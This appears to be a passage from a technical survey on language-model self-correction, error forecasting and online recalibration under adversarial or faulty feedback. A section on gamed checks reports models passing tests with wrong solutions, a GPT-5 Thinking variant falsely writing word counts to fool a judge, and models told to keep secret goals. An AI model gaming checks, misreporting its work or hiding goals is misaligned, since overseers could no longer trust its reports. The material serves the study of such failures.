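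As in the epidemic example, two conditional forecasts solve the problem. The system forecasts a 40% chance that the answer is wrong if left alone and a 14% chance if revised, so it can choose the revision and show the user 14%. Unlike a hospital choosing a treatment, a developer can test both options on the same case by keeping and grading both answers, so a false forecast about the rejected option would show up in the record.

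### Early failures and training for self-correction

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer, criticize their answers and then answer again. On 200 grade-school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. Because only 4.5% of its first answers were wrong, revision would have helped only if the share of wrong answers it corrected ($g$) had been more than 21 times the share of right answers it made wrong ($h$). GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

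Earlier papers had reported gains, but some of their systems used the correct answer to decide when to stop. With access to the correct answers, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the maths problems rose from 75.9% to 84.3%, because the model never revised a right answer and so $h$ was zero. Without that access, accuracy fell to 74.7% after two rounds. Other gains appeared only because the initial instructions were poor. In a writing task, Huang and colleagues raised the first score to 81.8% by stating the requirements clearly, and self-correction then lowered it to 75.1%.

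Training can change these rates. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) first trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to imitate successful corrections. The trained models often left their first answers almost unchanged, and their skill at correcting the original model's mistakes didn't carry over to the mistakes they made after training.

Their method, SCoRe, instead rewards the model for the results of its own attempts. The first stage of training works on the model's second answer while keeping its first close to what the original model would say. The second stage trains both answers, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one and a penalty for the reverse. The correct answers determine the rewards during training, but the model doesn't see them in the test.

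Before SCoRe training, the model's accuracy on 500 competition maths problems fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second. It corrected 10% of its wrong answers but changed 30% of its right answers to wrong ones, so revising an answer would have helped only if that answer had more than a 76% chance of being wrong. After training, accuracy rose from 60.0% to 64.4% between attempts. The model now corrected 14.5% of its wrong answers and changed only 2.3% of its right answers to wrong ones, with the second change accounting for most of the improvement. Together, these changes lowered the threshold for revising to a 14% chance of error.

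### Reasoning models and longer replies

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and often keep checking after reaching a result. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined this checking in eight such models on five sets of maths problems. More than 90% of the checks confirmed the existing answer, whether it was right or wrong. Checking took up 17% to 48% of the text but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also checked more on easy problems than on hard ones, although under the threshold they should do the reverse.

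Results also depend on how much a model may write before it gives a new answer. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) told small open models "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" after every answer, right or wrong. The task matters too. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) compared tasks that differ in how easily a model can check an answer. One was SAT, which asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. Such values are hard to find but easy to check.

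The table shows the repair and spoil rates from the two papers, with the threshold they imply.

| Model and task | Initial error rate | Repaired ($g$) | Spoiled ($h$) | Threshold | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge, up to 96 tokens | 34% | 12% | 8% | 41% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge, up to 1,024 tokens | 34% | 43% | 14% | 24% | +5.7 points |
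| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 24% | 74% | 0% | 0% | +18 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple-choice reasoning | 65% | 20% | 38% | 66% | −0.5 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 66% | 16% | 27% | 63% | +1.2 points |

The two small losses could be due to chance, but the gains in the second and third rows are clear. Longer replies helped Qwen3-4B mainly by letting it correct more mistakes. On Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro was more likely to spoil a given right answer than to correct a given wrong one, but it had so many wrong answers to correct that its score still rose slightly.

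Having a model revise every answer is therefore a poor general policy. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tried this with 29 open models. Revising lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on grade-school maths and 9 of 26 on causal inference.

Zhang also trained classifiers to decide whether to revise, based on the first answer and the model's confidence in it. For Qwen2.5-7B on the reading questions, accuracy was 80.8% with no revisions, 72.3% when the model revised every answer, and 86.0% with the classifier. But for Qwen3-Coder-30B on causal inference, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while using the classifier left it at 56.1%. These results are exploratory, because the surviving records don't show whether every classifier was tested on questions that weren't used to tune it.

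Even a fairly good predictor of whether a model's answers are right may do little to improve its accuracy. Lee altered Qwen3-4B's internal activations to make it keep answers that a predictor classified as right. The best predictors ranked a random right answer above a random wrong one about 81% of the time, but using them raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points, while a perfect predictor would have raised it by 6.9.

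### Mistakes that models catch only in other people's text

A model may fail to correct an answer because it lacks the knowledge or because it doesn't use what it knows. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these causes by placing the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the success rate was on average 64.5% lower when the mistake was in the model's reply. With that reduction, a model that corrects 80% of mistakes in a user's message would correct about 28% of the same mistakes in its own reply.

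Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake closed 89% of this gap. Ordinary training examples rarely contain such words, because people write and prefer answers without visible corrections. Examples generated by reasoning models contain many of them, and reasoning models had little or no gap.

However, Tsui planted these mistakes. The models also left some of their own mistakes uncorrected, and when a user presented the same text, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models could have caught at least this many, but they may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest.

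A model's judgement of its own work also depends on where the work appears. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked models to write fixes for software bugs and rate whether they were correct. When models rated the fixes in a fresh conversation, a working fix had a 99% chance of getting a higher rating than a failing one. That chance fell to 92% when they gave the rating in the next turn of the same conversation, and to 89% when they gave it in the same reply as the fix. Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect by itself, and longer reasoning didn't consistently remove the bias.

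One remedy, which *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes, is to have the model review its work in a new session, where it receives the work as outside text. This can help the model use knowledge it failed to apply the first time, but it doesn't give the model any new knowledge.

### Why the checker shares the author's mistakes

If an author and a checker each misjudge 10% of questions independently, only 1% of answers are both wrong and accepted. If they misjudge the same questions, that share rises to 10%. A model checking its own answers is close to the second case, because it still has the gaps in knowledge and the habits that produced the mistake.

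Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, tested how well six small open models that answer questions about medical images could check answers. On average, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. After adjustment for how lenient the checker was and how convincing the answering model's mistakes were, each model's odds of accepting a mistake were between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high when the mistake was its own rather than another model's.

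Even when the models answered again without seeing their first answer, they repeated 79% of their known mistakes in the same or a compatible form. Agreement between two attempts is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right. Over five rounds of checking and revising, at most 6% of initially wrong answers on any dataset ended up corrected, while at least 67% ended up wrong and accepted.

In a narrower check, the model first names a visible detail that would distinguish its answer from a rival answer. It then describes that detail in the image without seeing either answer, and the description is used to choose between them. With this check, the share of wrong answers accepted was 14.6 percentage points lower than with the best method that only hid the first answer.

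Better models may make mistakes that are harder to catch. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that weak models often contradict themselves, which makes their mistakes easier for a checker to spot, while strong models can build a consistent argument on an early mistake. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), the most accurate of three models corrected only 16.7% of its mistakes, while the other two corrected 26.8% and 29.1%. This may be because a strong model avoids the easy mistakes, so the ones it does make are harder to correct.

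Using a second model as the checker helps less than it would if the two models made mistakes independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or share a developer or base architecture.

### What an outside check adds

An outside check supplies information that the author's forecast lacks. Suppose a program has a 20% chance of being wrong, and a set of tests fails 80% of wrong programs and 2% of right ones. After a failure, the chance that the program is wrong is

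$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.02} \approx 91\%$$

After a pass, the probability that the answer is wrong is about 5%. With a revision threshold of 25%, the system should revise after a failure and stop after a pass.

Now suppose the model checks its own answers instead, rejecting 29% of the wrong ones (the average rate in the medical experiments) and, say, 20% of the right ones. A rejection raises the chance that an answer is wrong only from 20% to 27%, and an acceptance lowers it to 18%. Revising the rejected answers would then raise their accuracy by less than 1 percentage point.

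Tests can also lower $h$, because the system can run them on the revised answer and keep the original if the revised answer does worse. The correct-answer labels that Huang and colleagues used had a similar effect.

A proof checker, a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, is stricter still. Neither a persuasive argument nor the author's confidence affects the result. But the model may have mistranslated the question into formal language, in which case the checker accepts a valid proof of a different statement. Once the checker accepts a proof, an error forecast only has to cover the translation.

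### When the check can be gamed

Tests cover only some of the cases a program must handle, so a wrong program can pass them, and a model that keeps trying is more likely to find one. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of being right and a 2% chance of being wrong but passing anyway. After 100 independent attempts, the model has a 95% chance of having found a program that passes, but the first one to pass has only a one in three chance of being right, however many attempts the model makes.

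Training on the same tests makes this worse, because it rewards whatever passes. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an honest solution has a 10% chance of passing and a trick has a 50% chance, so the trick earns more reward.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to report such faults. After its answer, the model writes a separate confession that lists what the answer should have done and says whether it did. A judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and the confession doesn't affect the reward for the answer. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That percentage is of all cases, including those without violations, so the share of violations that went unconfessed was higher.

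OpenAI also trained the model with a judge that counted words badly. The task required sentences of exact lengths, and the model learned to write the required count after each sentence, whether or not it was true. The judge became worse at spotting failures in the answers. Yet the confessions became more accurate, even though the same judge was rewarding them, and near the end of training the model confessed to almost all of its failures.

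Barak and colleagues attribute this to confessing being much easier than doing the task. Even if a false denial would fool the judge half the time, the model gets more reward for honesty if the judge accepts true confessions more than half the time. A model that cheated can point to the evidence, and the judge only has to check one claim.

The explanation is weaker for denials. To check a report that nothing is wrong, the judge has to check the whole answer, which is the task it was bad at. If the judge can't find a fault, a false denial may receive as much reward as a true one. Confessions also cover only faults the model can recognize. Almost all the missed violations in OpenAI's tests involved unclear instructions or mistakes the model hadn't noticed, so confession training doesn't remove the errors that a model makes when answering and misses again when checking.

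Training a model to admit factual mistakes can also make it more willing to admit secret goals. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then truthfully said whether the answer was right. The researchers then gave it goals in unrelated tasks, such as booking only one airline whatever the price, and told it to keep them secret. When asked directly, the trained model nearly always admitted having a secret goal, while the original model always denied it. The training didn't stop the model from pursuing the goals.

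Later training for another purpose can change how often a model admits failure. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, took a small model that already reported many of its failures and trained it 20 times, rewarding it only for solving arithmetic puzzles. It solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures it admitted varied more widely, from 26% to 90%. In a further experiment, changing only the rounding errors in the training calculations made the share admitted vary from 19% to 85%. Penalising the model for drifting from its starting behaviour on failed answers made its admissions much more consistent, but the small model then solved fewer puzzles.

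## A deployed model recalibrated from feedback

A company can correct a deployed language model's error forecasts without changing the model by adding a separate program called a recalibration layer. The layer adjusts the model's forecast for each answer and shows the user the result. Whenever it receives feedback on whether an answer was right, it updates how it adjusts later forecasts. The theorems about adversaries then apply again, as long as the feedback is complete, prompt and true.

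### Online Platt scaling

A standard adjustment, Platt scaling, moves every forecast $p$ along one curve with two parameters:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p') = a \cdot \operatorname{logit}(p) + b, \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A value of $a$ between 0 and 1 pulls extreme forecasts towards 50%, and $b$ raises or lowers them all. Learner C from the first example forecast 10% and 90% for groups with error rates of 20% and 60%. Setting $a = 0.41$ and $b = -0.49$ corrects both forecasts.

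Developers usually fit the two parameters once, on old cases. *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2023) updates them after every outcome. On any sequence of outcomes, the adjusted forecasts then score nearly as well as the best fixed curve chosen in hindsight. If the model's own forecasts stay between 1% and 99%, the total logarithmic penalty over 10,000 rounds exceeds that of the best curve with $a^2 + b^2 \le 1$ by at most about 235, or 0.024 per round.

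The best curve may still be a bad one, and Dawid's adversary can defeat the method because it is deterministic. Gupta and Ramdas therefore add calibeating. They sort the adjusted forecasts into ten bins, and in each bin the layer either announces the share of wrong answers so far (tracking) or runs its own copy of Foster's randomized forecaster (hedging). Only hedging comes with a calibration guarantee against an adversary. With bins of width $\varepsilon$, the expected average calibration error after $T$ rounds is at most

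$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{2}{\varepsilon\sqrt{T}}$$

For ten bins, the bound is 25% after 10,000 rounds and 7% after a million. A single hedging forecaster without bins has a better bound but doesn't use the question, so keeping the model's information about which answers are risky takes more rounds. *Calibeating Made Simple* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has since shown that standard online-learning algorithms can do the calibeating step for proper scoring rules in general.

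In one of Gupta and Ramdas's simulations, the inputs drifted over 6,000 rounds, and the chance that the outcome was 1 switched between 10% and 90% from one range of inputs to the next. They trained a model on only the first 1,000 rounds. By rounds 3,500 to 4,000, the model's forecasts no longer matched the truth, and the recalibration layer replaced them with less confident forecasts of between 20% and 40%. In the last 500 rounds, the model's forecasts were the reverse of the truth, and the layer restored high accuracy by reversing them.

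They also sorted four public datasets so that the inputs drifted, for example by listing 12,000 bank customers roughly by age. Online Platt scaling had a lower calibration error than the unadjusted model or a fixed curve, but only slightly lower than a curve refitted at intervals. Tracking did best on all four datasets, although it has no calibration guarantee. Nobody chose the data to defeat the forecasts.

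Similar layers work on language models. *MARGIN* (2026) tested them on the models' stated confidence when the type of question changed. After a switch from science and maths questions to business questions, the unadjusted confidence had a calibration error of 18.7 points. Online Platt scaling reduced it to 3.2 points and the paper's method to 2.9, a difference that could be due to chance. After two switches to a new set of coding problems, online Platt scaling still left errors of 15.3 and 13.4 points, and the paper's method left 13.0 and 11.9.

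A layer also doesn't need randomness if it only has to pass a smoothed test. In *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Arbitrary Sequences*, Marx, Kuleshov and Ermon give a deterministic method that passes such tests even if the outcomes respond to the announced forecasts. The method also scores nearly as well as the best of several given forecasters. Some versions require a computation that is intractable in general, so the paper substitutes a gradient method with weaker guarantees.

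### Sets of answers that widen after a miss

A layer can also change its answer instead of its error forecast. Conformal prediction gives a set of answers that should contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It scores each candidate answer by how badly it fits the model's prediction, and leaves out candidates that fit worse than 90% of past right answers did. About 10% of the sets miss the right answer if new questions resemble the old ones, but the miss rate can take any value if the questions change.

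Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced, corrects for such changes with one adjustable number. Let $\alpha$ be the target miss rate, and let $m_t$ be 1 if the set in round $t$ misses the right answer and 0 otherwise. The layer builds each set as if the target were $a_t$, and then updates this level:

$$a_{t+1} = a_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - m_t)$$

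With a target of 0.1 and a step size $\gamma$ of 0.01, each miss lowers the level by 0.009, which widens later sets, and each hit raises it by 0.001, which narrows them.

The level can never go far outside the range from 0 to 1. Below 0, the set contains every possible answer, so it can't miss, and the level rises. Above 1, the set is empty, so it must miss, and the level falls. No step is longer than $\gamma$, so the level stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Adding up $T$ updates gives

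$$a_{T+1} = a_1 + \gamma\left(\alpha T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t\right)$$

and therefore

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t - \alpha\right| = \frac{|a_{T+1} - a_1|}{\gamma T} \le \frac{\max(a_1,\, 1-a_1) + \gamma}{\gamma T}$$

If the level also starts at 0.1, the gap after 10,000 rounds is at most 0.91/100, or 0.0091, on any sequence. Over those rounds, the layer misses between 909 and 1,011 times.

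Gibbs and Candès tried the method on daily stock volatility, with a step size of 0.005. They show four of the twelve stocks they examined. They chose these because sets with a fixed level clearly failed on them. For Fannie Mae, the fixed level failed during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive sets' miss rate over any two years stayed within the range expected if each set independently had a 10% chance of missing.

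### Why a deterministic rule can promise this

The layer forecasts a 10% chance in every round that the set misses. All rounds therefore belong to one group, and the calibration error is the difference between the actual and the expected number of misses, which is at most 91 however long the game lasts. Dawid's adversary can force an error of at least 5,000 on any deterministic forecaster in 10,000 rounds, but only with full control of the outcomes. It doesn't have that control here, because the layer can prevent a miss by listing every answer or cause one by listing none.

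The same power allows the layer to meet its target while being useless. Nine sets that contain every possible answer, followed by one empty set, give a miss rate of exactly 10%. An adversary can drive adaptive conformal inference into nearly the same pattern by always picking a right answer outside the set when it can. The level falls below 0 after 12 misses, and the layer then cycles through about nine complete sets and one miss. The overall miss rate also doesn't show which questions the misses fall on. If a tenth of the questions are medical, the sets could miss the answer to every medical question and to no others.

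Meeting the target makes some sets too wide and others too narrow, even on ordinary data. If every set independently had a 10% chance of missing, the number of misses in a million rounds would have a standard deviation of 300. Adaptive conformal inference with a step size of 0.01 allows at most 11 misses above the target and 91 below it, so it has to adjust the sets to offset chance variation.

Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, found the point at which a stricter long-run guarantee forces a rule further from ideal behavior. They compare the rule with an ideal one that knows the distribution and always has exactly the target chance of missing, counting the rounds in which only one of them misses. Suppose the rule must keep its coverage gap to order $T^{-\beta}$ on every sequence. On independent data, the smallest achievable count is of order $\sqrt{T}$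 for any $\beta$ up to 1/2, but above 1/2 the count must grow like $T^\beta$. A constant step size corresponds to $\beta = 1$, so the rule keeps disagreeing with the ideal one in a fixed share of rounds. Their own rule uses ordinary conformal sets and overrides them only when its record of misses is about to leave the permitted range.

For language models, the useful decision is often whether to answer at all. Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, use a layer that replaces an answer with "I don't know" if the model's confidence is below a threshold. The layer draws the threshold at random, favouring thresholds that have done well, and learns only from a thumbs up or down. A thumbs down on one answer counts against every threshold that would have let it through, so the layer learns almost as fast as it would from the correct answers.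 Over $T$ rounds, the number of wrong answers exceeds the target by at most order $\sqrt{T}$, even if an adversary reacts to all earlier rounds. They tested the method with GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.1.

Always abstaining would meet this target too, so the layer also penalizes abstentions. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) penalizes large prediction sets for the same reason. *CAS* (2026) uses adaptive conformal inference in a search agent whose policy keeps changing, so old calibration data soon stop being representative.

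### False reports

An attacker who can't change a model's answers may still be able to lie about them. The limit on the damage mentioned earlier, at most 1 per false report, has a short proof. Let $y_t$ be the true outcome and $\tilde y_t$ the reported one, and suppose $k$ reports are false. For the rounds with any one forecast value $p$, the triangle inequality gives

$$\left|\sum_{t:\,p_t = p} (y_t - p)\right| \le \left|\sum_{t:\,p_t = p} (\tilde y_t - p)\right| + \sum_{t:\,p_t = p} |y_t - \tilde y_t|$$

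The last sum counts the false reports in that group. Adding up the groups shows that the true calibration error exceeds the reported one by at most $k$. If 3% of the reports are false, the true average calibration error is at most 0.03 larger than the one in the layer's records.

A randomized layer's recorded error stays small only if the false reports, like the true outcomes, don't depend on the current draw. Someone who sees the displayed forecast before deciding whether to lie can make the report depend on the draw, which gives them the same advantage as a leaked forecast. A deterministic layer judged by a smoothed test doesn't have this problem. False reports can't add more than $k$ to its score either, because the checker's weights never exceed 1.

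An error in feedback that averages 3% across all answers can be much larger in one subject. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 answers are medical, and 400 of those are wrong. An attacker who reports 300 of the wrong ones as right makes the medical error rate look like 10% instead of 40%.

Adaptive conformal inference is more fragile. If random faults reverse 5% of the reports, the layer steers the reported miss rate to 10% when the true rate is only about 5.6%, so its sets are wider than necessary. If the faults reverse 10% of the reports, false alarms bring the reported miss rate to 10% even when the sets never miss, so the layer has to list every answer to meet its target.

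Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, point out that some false reports are easy to detect. The layer can ignore a report that a set containing every answer missed, or that an empty set hit, because neither is possible. With this filter, if 3% of reports are false, the gap between the actual and target miss rates grows by at most 0.03. Without it, their bound on this increase is 0.057, because false alarms can push the level far below 0, and the layer then needs many rounds to recover.

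They also use such sets as probes. From time to time the layer lists every answer or none, so it knows the true outcome in advance and can tell whether the report is false. Nine out of ten probes list every answer, which keeps the miss rate on target. The layer then corrects later reports for the false ones it has found. This works if faults are random or come in long stretches, but an attacker who recognizes the probes can report truthfully on them and lie about the rest.

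*Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) presents a method that removes the gap entirely when labels are wrong at random and at a known rate. *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback* (2026) acknowledges that its simulated feedback differs from real use, where the rate is unknown and some errors are reported more often than others.

### Missing reports

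True reports give no such protection if an adversary chooses which outcomes to reveal. Suppose the adversary hides $h$ outcomes, and all the revealed answers are right. The layer gets the same feedback whether the hidden answers are all right or all wrong, so in one of the two cases its expected calibration error is at least $h/2$.

A layer can also limit the extra error to $h/2$ on average by tossing a fair coin to fill in each hidden outcome. But if 97% of users never say whether an answer was right, the bound on the average error is above 0.48, hardly better than always forecasting 50%. More rounds don't help if the hidden share stays the same.

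Ordinary users can cause the same problem unintentionally. If they report half the wrong answers but only a tenth of the right ones, a model with a 20% error rate gets 10 reports of wrong answers and 8 of right ones for every 100 answers. A layer fitted to these reports without correcting for this imbalance will forecast a 56% chance of error.

Outcomes that go missing at random do much less harm. *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (2025) describes a version of adaptive conformal inference for outcomes that arrive with a known probability. If that probability is 5%, the layer multiplies each update by 20 so that the updates are right on average.

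A company can create this situation by choosing at random which answers to check. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) studies a layer that gets no feedback on whether the sets it gives users are right. In each round it either gives a set or requests the correct label, for instance by sending a language model's input to a human reviewer instead of an automatic safety monitor. Over a million rounds, it requests the label in about 1% of them. The expected share of rounds in which it gives a set containing the correct label falls short of the chosen level by an amount of order $T^{-1/3}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds. For a million rounds, this is also about 1% if we ignore constants. The guarantee holds for any sequence that an adversary fixes in advance.

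### Late reports

Some outcomes take weeks to arrive. If each forecast's outcome arrives before the forecast made $D$ rounds later, a layer can run $D$ copies of its procedure in turn, so that each copy receives the outcome of its last forecast before it makes another. The calibration error of the combined record is at most the sum of the copies' errors. If a single copy's error grows like $T^{2/3}$, the sum grows like $D^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$, so a delay of 1,000 rounds multiplies the bound by ten.

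*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) uses the same idea to extend Gibbs and Candès's bound. With the numbers above, the gap after 10,000 rounds is at most 0.0091 times the delay. A delay of ten rounds therefore allows a gap of up to 0.091, almost as large as the target. Raising the step size to 0.1 would reduce that limit to 0.01, but the sets would vary much more from one round to the next.

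How much a feedback delay matters depends on how fast conditions change. If the correlation between successive prediction errors is 0.99, a correlation of 0.90 remains after ten rounds, so feedback from ten rounds ago is still informative. If it is 0.6, less than 0.01 remains. In El Halabi and Brandt's simulations with errors correlated in this way, the delay relative to how long the correlation lasted predicted performance much better than the delay alone.

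Late feedback can also make a layer overreact. If 100 sets miss before the first report arrives, 100 separate updates lower the level by 0.9, even if a much smaller correction would have been enough. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) averages labels that arrive together into one update, which would lower the level by only 0.009. A system may also lack the capacity to track every pending answer. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) treats the choice of which answers to track, and for how long, as part of the design.

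Delay is also a danger for a randomized layer, because the draw is unlikely to stay hidden until the outcome is settled. A user who sees a forecast today can act on it before next month, when the outcome is settled.

### Reports from users the model has persuaded

Lee and colleagues' guarantee counts an answer as wrong if the user says it is. A user who believes a wrong answer gives it a thumbs up, which has the same effect on calibration as a lie. The bound for false reports applies, but the number of false reports grows with every persuaded user. If 20% of answers are wrong and users notice only half of the mistakes, the recorded error rate is 10%. The layer will forecast 10% and look perfectly calibrated in its own records.

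The forecast can make this worse, because people check less when they see a low chance of error. Suppose users notice a mistake with probability $0.25 + 2.5p$ after an error forecast of $p$. A layer that starts with the correct forecast of 20% gets reports of mistakes on 15% of answers. If it then forecasts 15%, the reported rate falls to 12.5%, and the forecasts keep falling towards 10%. They settle there because users then notice half of the mistakes, so the forecast matches the reported rate even though the model has been wrong on 20% of answers throughout.

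To detect the difference, someone has to grade a random sample of answers without relying on the model's explanation or seeing its forecast. More feedback from the same users can't reveal it, and neither can a stricter calibration test on their reports. A sample of 1,000 would measure a 20% error rate to within about 2.5 points, which is enough to distinguish it from 10%. If the model's arguments also persuade the graders, their grades will contain the same mistake as the users' reports.
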